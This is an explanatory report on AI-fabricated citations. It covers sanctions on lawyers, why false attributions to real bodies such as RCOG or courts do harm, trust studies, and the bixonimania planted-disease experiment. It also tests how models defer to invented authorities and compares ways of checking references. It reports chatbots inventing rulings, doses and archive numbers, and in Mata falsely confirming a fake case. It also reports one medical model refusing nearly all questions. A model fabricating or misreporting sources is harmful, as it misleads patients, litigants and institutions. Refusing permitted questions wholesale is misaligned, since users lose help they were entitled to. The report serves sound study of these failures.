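Lawyers kept making the same mistake after *Mata*, although Willison had hoped that the publicity would "inoculate" them against it. Counted by date of decision, US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem was "getting worse—not better". In Oregon, where a court imposed the $110,204 penalty, the state bar's general counsel said that false citations had become more common (Martinez and Frost, *AI fabrications in legal filings grow in Oregon, US*, 2026). The following month, the state's Supreme Court dealt with such citations for the first time, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

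The rise doesn't prove that sanctions have no effect, because the number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a false authority × share of those that a court notices and writes about

AI use and detection have probably both grown. More lawyers use AI, opponents know what to look for, and some judges now use software to check citations. The 2026 entries are running at about 2.25 times the 2025 pace. Suppose AI-assisted filings doubled between the two years and courts caught one and a half times as large a share of the false ones. Recorded cases would have tripled if lawyers were no more careful than before, so a rise of only 2.25 times would mean that the share of filings with a false authority had fallen by a quarter. With small enough increases in AI use and detection, the same rise would mean that lawyers had become more careless.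 Nobody has measured either factor well enough to choose between these explanations.

There are good reasons to doubt that modest fines do much to deter lawyers from filing unchecked briefs. Suppose a lawyer saves $1,200 of time by not checking a brief and risks a $3,000 fine, the median sum in the US entries. On money alone, checking pays only if the chance of a fine is above 40%. With Brigandi's bill of about $96,000, that threshold falls to 1.25%. Clarke made a similar point when he added legal fees to the fixed penalty for each fake, writing that "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living." Suspension and public embarrassment are further deterrents, but only for lawyers who realise they are taking a risk. Sanctions also do little to deter people who represent themselves once and have never heard of the problem, and such people make up most of the recorded cases.

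Courts could find out whether penalties deter fabricated citations by checking a random sample of filings instead of waiting for someone to complain. Oregon offers a natural test because its appeals court announced fixed penalties in December 2025. Researchers could check every citation in a sample of briefs from before and after that date, and compare the change with a neighbouring state without fixed penalties. If the share of briefs with an invented authority fell more in Oregon, that would be much better evidence of deterrence than any count of the people caught.

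## Why a real institution's name makes the error more harmful

RCOG's guideline suggests 60 mg of enoxaparin a day as the preventive dose for a pregnant woman who weighs 120 kg. A chatbot that answers 40 mg is giving too low a dose by that guideline. If it also attributes the 40 mg to RCOG, the dose is equally wrong, but the answer may well do more harm.

The argument that a real institution's name makes the error more harmful has four steps. Readers treat a trusted issuer as a reason not to check. Some issuers can set rules that people must follow, or influence how a court judges people's conduct. A precise reference looks like evidence that someone has already checked. People copy the error, and the copies become sources for other people and other models. Experiments support parts of this argument, but hardly any of them varied only the source.

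### How citations affect trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people online in March 2024 for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). Each person asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers that revealed a web address when the participant hovered over them. Some participants got addresses of relevant pages, while others got random addresses taken from answers to other people's questions.

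Trust averaged 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had citations.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13, which could easily be chance. The gap between the two is also odd, because valid and random citations looked identical until someone hovered over them. Participants checked only about a tenth of the answers, so seeing a random address would have had to lower trust by about 2.7 points each time to produce the 0.27-point gap. Yet trust still averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations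 someone had checked, so the gap probably reflects differences between the two groups of people. The safest conclusion is that a bracketed number raised trust by a few tenths of a point and that people rarely looked at what was behind it.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) gives better evidence on false references, from a much larger experiment. A representative sample of 4,927 American adults saw answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, including how often adults need vaccines. They rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and how willing they would be to share it with a friend. Reference links raised both trust and willingness to share, and broken or invented links raised them as much as valid ones.

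It is less clear that trust stops people from checking. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who checked citations tended to give lower ratings, perhaps because sceptical people check more. Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI results more spent less time evaluating them but clicked more.

Neither experiment tested the effect of a famous name. The closest evidence comes from *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of how chatbots could show users which statements to rely on. Participants said they judged credibility partly by the type of source, such as a government website or an academic paper, and partly by reputation. Some thought one source was enough if it was credible. Their actual behavior may differ from these descriptions.

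Trusting a well-known name is usually reasonable. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) found that over 75% of the health sources ChatGPT cited came from established publishers, a broad category that included government agencies, medical journals, news outlets and Wikipedia. A well-known name beside an answer therefore often links to a real page, so readers have little reason to suspect the occasional fabricated reference.

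A direct test would show people the same wrong dose attributed to no source, a made-up institute, or RCOG, and record how many looked the dose up. No such experiment appears to have been published.

### What an issuer's authority adds

A reader can weigh an anonymous claim against other advice, but a claim credited to a court may seem to settle the question. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a tenant with a good case against her landlord that the Supreme Court has ruled out claims like hers, and she drops it. Without the Court's name, she might have asked a lawyer or pursued the case anyway.

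Doctors face a weaker version of this pressure. A guideline is relevant evidence in a negligence claim, so a doctor who believes RCOG limits a dose to 40 mg may hesitate to prescribe 60 mg, even if it seems right for the patient. The pressure grows if the answer also overstates the guideline's force, as GPT-5.2 often did with weak recommendations.

The harm that a real institution's name adds should depend on the institution's actual powers, but many readers don't know what those are. A patient may mistake a college's suggestion for a rule, and then the college's name could do as much harm as a regulator's.

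Officials can also base decisions about other people on a false authority. In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, a prosecutor cited a nonexistent ruling in her reasons for continuing to prosecute a child.

### Why precise details mislead

A person who cites section 8, page 24 of a guideline has normally opened it, because finding the page takes some effort and making one up would be dishonest. So readers have good reason to treat such details as a sign of care. One participant in *When Should I Trust This?* felt a link made it seem as if "they actually went in and did research".

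A language model working from memory can generate a page number as easily as any other word, and Niimi found such numbers unreliable even for famous papers. When a model answers from memory, the details that most suggest a source was checked are therefore among the most likely to be wrong. They are better evidence when a product has retrieved the document, though the link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

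*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a 2026 viewpoint article, describes a similar effect, which it calls "clinical language shielding". According to the article, medical terms, plausible reasoning and false references lead readers to judge an answer by its language instead of its content. The idea is plausible, but one of the main studies cited in support tested language models, not human readers. No experiment described here varied how precise a reference was. In the closest one, five citations raised readers' trust no more than one did, which suggests that readers respond mainly to the presence of a citation.

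### Whether models defer to authority too

Models increasingly summarise documents for people. If a model accepts a false claim because of its supposed source, it can spread an error that a human reader might have questioned.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with invented facts and invented sources, so that the models couldn't draw on anything they had learned about either. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, building or company. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers then repeated the question with each table credited to a source, such as a fictional town's civil registry or a social media user, and measured how far the model's probabilities moved:

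source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of A without them

If a model gives A a probability of 50% with no sources, and 70% when a government agency backs A and a private individual backs B, the source preference is 0.20.

All 13 models favoured information with a source over information without one, even when the source was a random social media user. Eleven ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. These agencies had no track record, so an official-sounding name was enough for the models to favour them.

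Preferring a civil registry to a stranger is sensible when the attribution is true, but the models had no way to check it. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", at least six models gave it a probability below 3%, although the tables contained nothing that could settle the question. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59% without sources and 46% with them.

In medicine, the largest test is a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* led by Mahmud Omar of Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes its three sets of material: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by doctors. One altered note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this. (Mount Sinai gives the scale as nine models and over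 a million prompts, but other accounts give 20 models and 3.4 million.)

The researchers asked the models to identify false medical claims, first with neutral wording and then with various bad arguments attached. The figures below come from accounts of the study by Science-Based Medicine, Medical Brief and Dennstädt (*Medical False Statements*).

| Material and wording | False claims the models accepted |
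|---|---|
| All material, neutral wording | 32% |
| All material, endorsed by a senior clinician | 34.6% |
| All material, with a warning about ignoring the advice | 33.9% |
| Discharge notes only, neutral wording | 46.1% |
| Reddit posts only, neutral wording | 8.9% |

The appeal to authority raised the models' susceptibility by only about three percentage points, though Science-Based Medicine describes the increase as dramatic. Most of the other bad arguments made models less likely to accept a claim. Saying that many people supported a claim cut acceptance by almost 20 points, so the senior doctor's endorsement stands out mainly because it didn't lower acceptance. The endorsement also came from an unnamed clinician, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the prompt credited the claim to a real college.

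The gap between discharge notes and Reddit posts is much larger, at 37 points. Part of it may come from the claims used. Doctors wrote the false recommendations to fit into real notes, whereas the Reddit myths were already in circulation, and the models may have learned from articles debunking them. The Reuters headline *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) therefore goes a little further than the evidence. To separate the effect of format from that of content, researchers would have to put the same false claim in both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

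GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B-it accepted more than 60%. Some models trained for medicine did worse than general ones. The medical model MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), tested how models respond to a falsehood that nobody asks them to question. The researchers wrote 300 patient cases, each with one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Six models elaborated on the made-up detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Making the models' output less random didn't significantly reduce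 the errors.

The planted details were not attributed to any institution, so this study shows that models often build on a falsehood even without a trusted name. If a user pastes in a fabricated guideline, the model may well add a rationale and a treatment plan. The models in all three studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

### How an invented disease spread

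Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made up an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether it would appear in chatbots' answers. Its symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Her team began publishing about it in early 2024 and eventually put out two blog posts and two preprints. The team left obvious clues in the preprints, including thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and, in at least one, the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

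According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers were to questions that described only the symptoms.

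One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a fictional disease and has a fictional lead author. It went online on 6 May 2024, so the April answers can't have come from it. They probably came from the earlier material through web search, since new text usually takes months to reach a model through training.

Some researchers then cited the preprints in scientific papers, apparently without reading them. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* covers one such paper, which the journal *Cureus* retracted. The preprint server withdrew the May paper on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it. By then, the claim had appeared in other places that the withdrawal didn't correct.

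This is good evidence that copies of an invention can become sources for people and models, though the published examples don't show how often chatbots repeated the claim. The experiment also didn't use the name of a well-known medical body; a format that looked like a scientific paper was enough. A false guideline credited to RCOG might spread more easily, since it would have no jokes to warn the reader, but nobody has tested this.

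Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could make models choose it over a claim from a more credible source. Extra training reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the models' original preference for credible sources. Without such training, a model might choose a false dose repeated on several web pages over the correct dose on the college's single page. The experiment put all the repeated claims into one prompt, so it is only a rough guide to how models handle web search results.

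### What it costs the institutions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) runs an archive that historians use heavily. The ICRC warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two of these inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. By December 2025, the ICRC was one of a growing number of institutions with this problem, according to heise online's *AI*.

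Each such request takes staff time, and a false one can take longer than a real one because an archivist who can't find a document has to consider whether the reader miscopied the number, another archive holds the document, or the catalogue is incomplete. A published book is easier to rule out than an archival letter, because library catalogues around the world would list the book, while the letter may exist in only one copy.

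The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT writes 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email, Scientific American reports. Not all of those questions contain a false reference. As an illustration, a library that receives 1,000 reference questions by email each month would get 150 from ChatGPT at that rate. If a third of those asked for something that doesn't exist, and each took half an hour, staff would lose 25 hours a month. No institution appears to have published a full account of the actual burden.

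The ICRC also has to defend its reputation, so its notice tells readers that a missing document "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information". A suspicion that it is hiding records could damage an organisation whose archives cover wars and prisoners, and a chatbot's precise catalogue number makes that suspicion more believable. The notice overstates chatbots' limits when it says that they always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. Models can decline to answer, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in the test by Topaz and colleagues.

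Invented documents could also make people doubt genuine ones. A lawyer might dismiss an inconvenient but real ruling as an AI invention, or a patient might ignore a real safety notice. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. Ding and colleagues found that after participants checked a random citation, their trust in later answers did not fall significantly. That result is weak evidence about trust in an institution over years, because it concerns trust in a chatbot over a few minutes.

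### Objections to the argument

A named source is easier to check than a vague claim. If a chatbot writes that "experts recommend" 40 mg, a pharmacist has nowhere to start, whereas an answer that cites guideline 37a gives her a document to open. This is a strong objection, but an error stays hidden if nobody looks:

share of errors caught = share of readers who check × share of checks that find the error

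Suppose 30% of readers check a vague claim and half of those checks reveal the error. Readers then catch 15% of the errors. If naming a trusted institution makes checks 95% effective but only 10% of readers check, they catch 9.5%. The name would help readers catch more errors only if more than about 16% of them checked. The 10% is close to the share of cited answers that Ding and colleagues' participants checked, but the other figures are invented, and nobody has measured them for institutional references. The name probably helps pharmacists and librarians catch more errors, because they know where to look, but leads patients to catch fewer.

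This argument applies only to false attributions. If chatbots stopped naming sources altogether, readers would have no way to confirm even the true statements.

Lawyers and doctors have a duty to check references, whatever name is on them, but this duty mainly determines who is to blame when something goes wrong. Courts have punished lawyers for failing to check, and the rising number of cases shows that many lawyers don't check. Patients have no such duty, and self-represented litigants often don't know how to check.

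In many recorded cases, someone caught the error before it changed the outcome. In *LYC* the judges held that the invented ruling had made no difference, and the lawyers' clients in *LNU v. Blanche* won their appeal. But these cases are on record only because someone noticed the error, and an invented ruling that persuaded a tenant to drop her claim would never reach a judge.

### How much evidence of injury exists

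There appears to be no publicly documented case in which a patient's physical injury was traced to a guideline or dose that a chatbot falsely credited to an institution. The medical studies described above scored answers and did not follow patients. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026, but such a ranking is a warning about risk and does not measure how many injuries have occurred.

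Legal harm is better documented. The plaintiffs in *Couvrette* permanently lost their claims, and the defendant in *Farris* had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. But in both cases, the harm came from the court's response to the false authorities, not from anyone following them.

The lack of recorded injuries is weak evidence that none have occurred. A patient who takes too little of an anticoagulant and develops a clot might have developed one even on the right dose, and a doctor investigating the case may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Hospitals could begin to find out by asking on their incident forms whether anyone consulted a chatbot about the treatment and what source it gave.

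## How to check a reference before relying on it

The most reliable way to check an institutional reference is to find the document on the issuer's website and read the cited passage. This usually takes a few minutes for one guideline or ruling. Software helps with long lists, but it often flags real references as false, and most programs check only whether a source exists.

### Checking by hand

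1. Identify the issuer. Britain and the United States each have a college of obstetricians and gynaecologists, for example, and an answer may mix them up.
2. Find the document on the issuer's own website or register, without using the chatbot's link. Search by number as well as title, and include withdrawn documents.
3. Open the full document. An AI summary above a list of search results is no substitute, and was probably the source of the false ruling in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*.
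4. Find the passage. If the page number is missing or wrong, search for the drug, the figure or a few distinctive words.
5. Compare the passage with the answer. A dose has to match in drug, amount, frequency, type of patient and purpose. Then check whether the issuer ordered the action, recommended it or only suggested it.
6. Confirm that the document is current. For a guideline, look at the issuer's present list. For a judgment, find out whether a later court reversed or overruled it.

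If the document doesn't turn up at the second step, it may still be real, so it's worth asking the issuer or a librarian. It isn't safe to rely on the document until someone finds it.

### A guideline dose

Suppose a chatbot gives this false answer: "Green-top Guideline No. 37a requires 40 mg of enoxaparin a day for a pregnant woman who weighs 95 kg."

The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists and its guideline are both real. In the dosing table, a woman of 95 kg falls in the band from 91 to 130 kg, for which the College suggests 60 mg a day, not 40. The word "requires" is also wrong, because the doses are only suggestions.

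The 2015 edition appears to be current, but the checker should confirm this on the College's website. The reference names a real document but gets the dose and the force wrong.

Before discarding the 40 mg figure, the checker should ask how far along the pregnancy is, because 40 mg is NHS England's dose at this weight for high-risk women before their first full appointment. If the question was about that stage, the chatbot may have given the right dose but named the wrong organisation.

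### A judgment

The prosecutor in *LYC* cited *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529. "EWCA Crim" stands for the Criminal Division of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and "3529" means the division's 3,529th judgment of 2024.

A checker can look up a judgment in Find Case Law, the National Archives' register of judgments since 2001. Its web addresses contain the court, year and number, so a checker can search by citation. This is better than searching by name, because courts often hide the identities of the people involved, as the Court of Appeal did in *R v BXQ* (2025), number 1088 of its year. Many cases could therefore share a name such as *R v J*.

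The division's numbering almost certainly didn't reach 3529 in 2024. Doughty Street Chambers' *Criminal Appeals Bulletin*, a barristers' newsletter, covers a December 2023 judgment numbered 1491. The Court of Appeal's *R v Kozhem Nawzad Noori*, dated 18 December 2025, is number 1736. The judges would have had to issue about twice as many judgments in 2024 as in 2023 or 2025 to reach 3529. Only the number of the last 2024 judgment would settle this.

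This comparison works only within one court and over a few years. A collection of judgments on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data and AI models, includes number 2952 from November 2008, so the same division was once much busier. According to Bot Mutiny, the *LYC* judgment is number 2778 of 2026, which is not unusual because all parts of the High Court share one sequence.

A plausible number is only weak evidence that a citation is real. If the false citation had ended in 1200, it would have passed this test, and only a search of the register would have exposed it. A search can also miss a real judgment. Reporting restrictions covered the December 2023 judgment for a year, so someone who searched for it in mid-2024 might have found nothing. In that situation, the checker should ask the court for a copy, because one from the person citing the case could also be invented, as in *Mata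 v. Avianca*.

There is no such doubt about *R v J*. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes the judges as saying "it is agreed, that this decision does not exist".

A replacement citation needs all the same checks as the original. The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB* [2009] UKHL 20, a decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court. The court, year and number all differ from those in her original citation, so a typing error is unlikely. The boy's lawyers disputed that her legal principles came from *JTB*, but accepted that several of them were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected their criticisms of the rest. A statement of law can be right even when its citation is false, so a checker should record separately whether each is correct.

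### How automatic checkers work

A typical reference-checking program first splits each reference into its title, authors, year and identifier. It looks up the identifier, if there is one, and compares the official record with the reference. It also searches databases for the title. A few programs also read the source to check whether it supports the claim.

Titles rarely match letter for letter, so the program needs a rule for near misses. Naser used a score out of 100:

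score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of different words across both titles. Suppose each title has ten words and they share eight. There are twelve different words, so the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. If the authors and year match, the score is 40 + 20 + 20 = 80, just enough for a confirmed match. If the year is wrong, the score drops to 60 and the program classes the reference as hallucinated. When a second model with web search checked 75 references that this rule had classed as hallucinated, it classified eight of them as real.

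*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares five free checkers on 104 references from three academic documents. Badalova and Mayr had already verified 71 by hand and found problems with the other 33, including wrong titles, broken DOIs and untraceable works.

| Checker | Problems caught, of 33 | Real references flagged, of 71 | Share of flags that were right |
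|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Even the best checkers were wrong about half the time when they flagged a reference. Badalova and Mayr blame errors in reading PDFs, gaps in the databases and incomplete records. The test is too small to rank the checkers, since 26 of the 33 problems came from one document. All five checkers also rely on academic databases, so they would probably do worse on guidelines and rulings.

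A program can also look for suspicious patterns in a reference's text, without searching for the source. Naser trained one to do this. References classed as hallucinated used "et al." 5% of the time, compared with 22% for verified ones. Given one reference of each kind, the program rated the hallucinated one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, and about 83% when the references came from a language model whose references it hadn't been trained on. Many of its clues concern authors and journals, which guidelines and rulings often lack.

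Software is more useful for repairing the details of a real reference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* gave three search-enabled models a tool that fetches the publisher's own record. The share of references with every detail right rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The models did best when they finished searching before revising the reference against the record. Revising as a separate step made 0.8% of details worse, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and revised in one step.

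### Why a working identifier is not enough

Seifi and Seyfi looked up every DOI and PubMed number in the neurocritical care test, in which three chatbots answered without search. Of the 85 fabricated references, 46 (54.1%) had no identifier, 36 had a broken or wrong one, and three had one that resolved. Looking up identifiers would have exposed 36 of the fabricated references, or 42%.

The three identifiers that resolved are puzzling, because the study counted an identifier as correct only if it led to a publication with the cited title and authors, and no such publication exists for an invented article. Perhaps each led to a real article that resembled the invented one. Whatever the explanation, a reader who clicked the link and saw a real article on the right subject could easily have stopped checking.

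A missing identifier doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated either, because 14.1% of the fully accurate references had none. By the study's figures, about 45% of the references without an identifier were fabricated, compared with about 20% of those with one. That difference helps in deciding what to check first, but it depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3, for example, supplied an identifier for all eight of its fabricated references.

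Rao and colleagues describe older studies that found similar problems. In 2023, Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT for references on a medical topic and got five invented titles with PubMed numbers that belonged to unrelated papers. When they asked again, the titles stayed the same but the years and PubMed numbers changed. Walters and Wilder found links in 18% of fabricated references but only 5% of real ones, so a reference with a link was, if anything, more likely to be fabricated.

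A reference's identifier helps only if the reader opens the page it leads to and checks that the title, issuer and date match those in the reference. For a guideline, the edition has to match too.

### Checking links and letting the model correct them

A program can test a web address in seconds. In their April 2026 paper, Rao and colleagues tested the addresses that commercial models and research agents cited, then gave three models a tool to check and correct their own. (Research agents search many times and write long reports.)

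For the first part, they used the answers ten systems gave to 100 research questions. They requested each address and looked up the ones that failed to load in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classed the address as stale, meaning the page had once existed. If not, they classed it as hallucinated. The archive is incomplete, so some "hallucinated" addresses may have been real pages that it never saved.

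Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of cited addresses failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% were classed as hallucinated. Google's research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, was the worst on both measures and cited 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's agent hallucinated only 3.5% of its addresses, so agents don't always invent more. Four OpenAI models with search had no stale addresses, so every failed address looked invented. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results.

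They then built urlhealth, a short program that labels a web address as live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown. Three models answered 435 expert questions with access to the program and could replace any address it flagged.

| Model | Failed addresses without urlhealth | Failed addresses with urlhealth | Labelled unknown with urlhealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
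| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

This is a large improvement, but the third column probably overstates it. The paper's breakdown lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably hallucinated and 0.6% more as dead, which doesn't fit a total of 0.6%, though the breakdown may include addresses that the model proposed and then dropped. Some addresses in the unknown group also failed. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown addresses from uncorrected answers in a real browser, 11% were dead, while the rest worked or were behind paywalls and other blocks. If the same share applies after correction, roughly 2% to 5% of each model's addresses were still bad.

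The model also has to act on the result. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 48 hallucinated addresses remained, and 7.5% of its final addresses didn't work.

Urlhealth tests only whether a page exists. A model could pass every test by linking each claim to the College's home page.

### Why most alarms can be false

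Invented references are rare in published papers, so even a fairly accurate checker will flag mostly real ones. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 references, 27 of which are fabricated. That is the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for a large biomedical archive. The first round of title matching in their study failed for 4.9% of references, across all the archives they examined. A checker that flags every failed match at that rate raises 490 flags. If all 27 fakes are among them, the share of flags that are right is:

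27 ÷ 490 = 5.5%

The checker catches at most 27 fakes, since it may miss some, so at least 463 of its flags are false alarms. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, checking them all takes about 82 hours.

Zhao and colleagues cut the failed matches to 1.54% by removing non-academic sources and cleaning up titles. The checker would then raise 154 flags, which take about 26 hours to investigate, and the ceiling rises to:

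27 ÷ 154 = 17.5%

More than four in five flags are still false. For half of them to be right, failed matches would have to fall to 0.54%.

A flag is much more likely to be correct when the references come straight from a chatbot. Suppose 28.3% of 10,000 references are fabricated, as in the neurocritical care test, and the checker fails to match about 4.6% of the real ones, as in the first calculation. It flags about 2,830 fabricated references and 333 real ones, so 89% of its flags are correct. Checking a chatbot's references before they go into a document is therefore far more efficient than looking for fakes after publication.

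The cleaning step creates a serious problem for institutional references. A program that discards "non-academic" sources to reduce false alarms may also discard guidelines, safety notices and judgments, and would then not flag an invented one. A hospital or law firm should check such references against the issuer's register instead.

### Asking the model again

A model tends to repeat a real reference it has learned well, while an invented reference is more likely to change between attempts. Researchers have used this since at least 2023, when Manakul and colleagues introduced SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers to the same question and checks them for disagreements. It worked well on biographies written by GPT-3. Agrawal and colleagues then applied the idea to references. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, the models gave inconsistent author lists for invented papers but usually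 gave the correct authors for real ones.

Naser's more recent results support the method. References that a model repeated across runs were about three times as likely to match a real work as those it gave only once. Agreement between models was a stronger sign that a reference was real. Titles from only one model matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more.

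To try this on a guideline, a reader can ask for its title, year and the advice in question in several new conversations, without including the earlier answer. If the year or dose keeps changing, the answers are probably guesses. Asking "Is this guideline real?" in the same conversation is much less useful. In *Mata*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had fabricated was real and got a false confirmation.

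Judging references by whether they are repeated also leads to mistakes in both directions. More than a quarter of the one-off references were real, and rejecting all one-off references would tend to remove obscure or recent documents. About one in nine repeated references didn't match a real work. Related models' answers aren't independent either. The lists of titles from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had an overlap of 0.54, where 1 means identical, while most pairs of models were between 0.15 and 0.25.

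Asking models the same question again is a good way to decide which references to check first, but agreement between the answers doesn't confirm any of them. Search can make models agree on something false, as probably happened with the invented disease bixonimania. A model may also confuse two institutions' doses in the same way every time.

### Invented content in a real document

The false claim about enoxaparin at 95 kg would pass almost every automatic check described above. Guideline 37a exists, its title matches and a link to it works. The model might give the same wrong dose each time someone asks. In the test on Colombian law, citations to real provisions that didn't support the claim far outnumbered citations to invented ones.

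Some programs compare the claim with the text of the source. Rao and colleagues describe one, SemanticCite, that sorts citations into supported, partly supported, unsupported and uncertain, with 84% accuracy. Such programs need the full text. In another test, on 6,350 citations that experts had confirmed as misleading, accuracy was nearly perfect when the source was free to read but between 66% and 80% when it was behind a paywall. Programs can also misread the text when they have it, as the automated checker in the cardiology guideline study often did.

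The table gives a rough judgment of which errors each method is likely to catch.

| Method | Invented document | Invented content | Overstated force | Outdated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the identifier | Often, if there is one | No | No | Rarely |
| Matching the title | Usually | No | No | Rarely |
| Testing the link | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Asking the model again | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
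| Software that reads the source | Only if it reports missing sources | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Reading the document on the issuer's site | Usually | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Someone with 200 references and time to read only 30 should first look up all 200 by title or in a register, and set aside any they can't find. They should then spend their reading time on references that passed and that someone will act on, such as those giving a dose, a legal holding or a deadline.

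## How supplying the real documents reduces fabrication, and where it fails

Checking references afterwards is slow, so many products use retrieval, in which a program finds documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. The medical and legal tests suggest that retrieval makes invented documents much rarer but doesn't stop models from misreporting real ones. When the search finds the wrong passages, the answer can be worse than one the model gives from memory.

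*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) shows how poorly a model can cite sources when it is not given documents. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for PubMed IDs to support its answers about rare neuromuscular diseases. Of the 577 IDs it gave, 34 (5.9%) did not exist, 455 (78.9%) belonged to real but unrelated articles, and 88 (15.3%) belonged to relevant ones.

### How retrieval works

Radke, Diller and colleagues (2025) describe each step of a typical system in *A multi-query, multimodal, receiver-augmented solution to extract contemporary cardiology guideline information*. They first collected European Society of Cardiology guidelines published since 2015, keeping only the newest on each topic. They converted the PDFs to text and corrected the conversion errors by hand. Their program then split the text into passages at the headings, but kept each table whole.

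The program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Radke and colleagues also had a model write related questions to widen the search, and added a keyword search for diseases and drugs. A ranking step kept the ten most useful results.

The program then gives these extracts to the model along with the question. The answers were incomplete when there were too few extracts, and the model could overlook important material in the middle when there were too many. The model is instructed to use only the extracts, prefer newer ones, and cite its sources in the answer. The user can open the original passages to check.

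Each step can go wrong in its own way. The examples below use RCOG's guideline on clots in pregnancy.

| Step | Example of a failure | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and dating | The collection still contains the 2009 edition | The answer cites the old edition or mixes advice from both |
| Splitting | The dosing table breaks in half, separating doses from their column headings | A dose appears without a drug or weight band, or with the wrong one |
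| Searching | The user writes "blood thinner" and the search misses "low-molecular-weight heparin" | The extracts concern another subject |
| Passing extracts to the model | The right row is buried among dozens of passages | The answer leaves out something that the extracts contain |
| Answering | The model fills a gap from memory | A figure in the answer appears in none of the extracts |
| Citing | The model cites the dosing table for how to treat an existing clot | The link opens a real passage that doesn't contain the claim |

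The last failure is hard to prevent because a model can write a statement from memory and then attach a real extract to it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that uses retrieval. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

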